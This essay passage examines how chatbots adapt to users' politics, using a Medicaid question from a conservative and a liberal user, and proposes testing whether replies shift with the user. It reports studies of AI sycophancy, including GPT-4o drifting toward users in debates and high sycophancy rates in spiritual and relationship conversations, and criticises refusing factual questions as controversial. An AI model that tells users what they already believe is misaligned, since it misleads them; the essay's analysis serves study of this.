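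OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, along with passages on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that these were never matters of style, so even people who write and study such rules disagree about what counts as style.

Models can fall well short of the aims in published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which reports sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Relationship advice may be difficult because the chatbot usually gets only one side of the story.

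### Adapt the style, keep the substance

Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved toward its users in debates. They recommend that designers balance responsiveness with a stable stance, especially on moral and political questions. In practice, this usually means adapting the chatbot's style to the user without changing the substance of its answers.

Suppose two Americans ask about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Carol, a conservative, types "are illegal aliens getting medicaid". Dan, a liberal, writes a careful paragraph asking whether undocumented immigrants are eligible. The facts are the same for both. Federal law excludes these immigrants from ordinary Medicaid, but it pays for emergency treatment through the program, and some states cover some of them with state money.

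The proposal works well for much of the reply. Carol can get two plain sentences and Dan a longer explanation with the relevant laws, and the two answers won't contradict each other.

It becomes difficult when the chatbot has to name the people concerned. "Illegal aliens" emphasizes the breach of the law, while "undocumented immigrants" suggests that the problem is missing paperwork. A chatbot that copies each user's term reinforces two opposed ways of seeing the issue. If it says "undocumented immigrants" to both Carol and Dan, Carol may reasonably think it has sided with Dan, and he could make the same complaint if it said "illegal aliens" to both.

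"Immigrants without legal status" is closer to neutral, though some people on each side will dislike it. In a short reply, the chatbot can avoid choosing a term by writing "Federal law excludes them from ordinary Medicaid", because the user has already named the group. A longer reply will eventually have to name the group itself.

The order of the facts can also favor one side. Carol's reply might open with emergency treatment and the state programs, and Dan's with the federal exclusion. Even if every sentence in both replies were true, each user would become more confident in what they already suspected. "Substance" therefore has to include which facts the chatbot selects, which it puts first and how much space it gives them.

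OpenAI's rule against guessing at preferences helps here, since Carol's wording is a clue to her politics but not a request for a conservative answer. The rule doesn't cover what to call the immigrants, though. Carol's case is difficult, and Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases.

### Should a chatbot keep its opinions to itself?

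A chatbot that declines to give opinions can't hand its own verdict to millions of people, but it still influences them through the facts and arguments it selects. Developers also have to decide which questions are matters of opinion. Whether the government should cover more immigrants is one, but whether it covers them now is a factual question. A chatbot that refused to answer Carol's question because immigration is controversial would be useless to her.

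Refusing to give an opinion can also hide a view the user would want to know about. If a model consistently favors one side when it edits or summarizes texts, a user may be better off hearing that opinion and discounting it than being told the model has none.

Another option is to present several views. The chatbot could set out the arguments about expanding coverage, including cost, public health, fairness to taxpayers and the duty to treat the sick. Carol and Dan could weigh these, and each might find an argument they hadn't considered. However, somebody must choose the views and decide how much space each one deserves. Giving them equal space makes a fringe position look stronger than it is, while allocating space by popularity favors whatever most people already think. And if everyone gets the same four arguments, public debate may narrow to those four, a form of the homogenization researchers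 have already seen in essays.

The chatbot could reduce this last problem by asking for the user's own reasons before offering any. Dan might raise a consideration that isn't on the model's list. Many users would find the extra step annoying, though, so it suits an essay or a hard decision better than a quick question.

### Would more varied wording help?

Developers could keep chatbots from spreading a uniform voice by making them vary their words. To avoid pushing the language in either direction, a chatbot would have to choose words about as often as people do. Suppose that before ChatGPT, people wrote "show" 90 percent of the time and "underscore" 10 percent of the time in a certain kind of sentence. A model that picks each word half the time is more varied than one that always writes "underscore", but it still uses "underscore" five times as often as people did.

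Varying the wording can also confuse readers. If a set of instructions calls the same part a "bracket", a "mount" and a "support", readers may look for three parts. The chatbot should pick one name for each thing and keep using it.

A chatbot can achieve both aims by keeping the user's term where it is accurate and neutral. Nora reads about "folders" throughout, another user reads about "directories", and the chatbot doesn't lead them to use the same word. But this doesn't change which arguments the chatbot brings up, and those affect people's opinions more than its choice of terms does.

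### Checking whether the answer depends on the user

Developers can test for unwanted adaptation by sending the same question from users with different politics, dialects or names and comparing the content of the replies. Models give somewhat different answers every time, so the test also needs repeated runs with the same user.

Suppose a chatbot answers Carol's question 100 times and Dan's 100 times. It puts emergency treatment first in 70 of its replies to Carol and 40 of its replies to Dan, a gap of 30 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is:

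√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067

The gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. To find the cause, the developers could have Carol write "undocumented immigrants" and Dan write "illegal aliens". If the gap reversed, the chatbot would be responding to the term rather than to any other difference between the two users.

A chatbot should sometimes give different users different answers. A user in a state that covers immigrant children should hear about that program, and a doctor may need details that a patient doesn't. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which facts about a user may change the content of an answer. An answer about children's coverage, for example, can clearly depend on where the user lives but shouldn't depend on how they vote.

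A chatbot that gave Carol and Dan the same slanted answer would still pass the test, so developers also need to check the answer itself for slant, preferably with reviewers who disagree about immigration.
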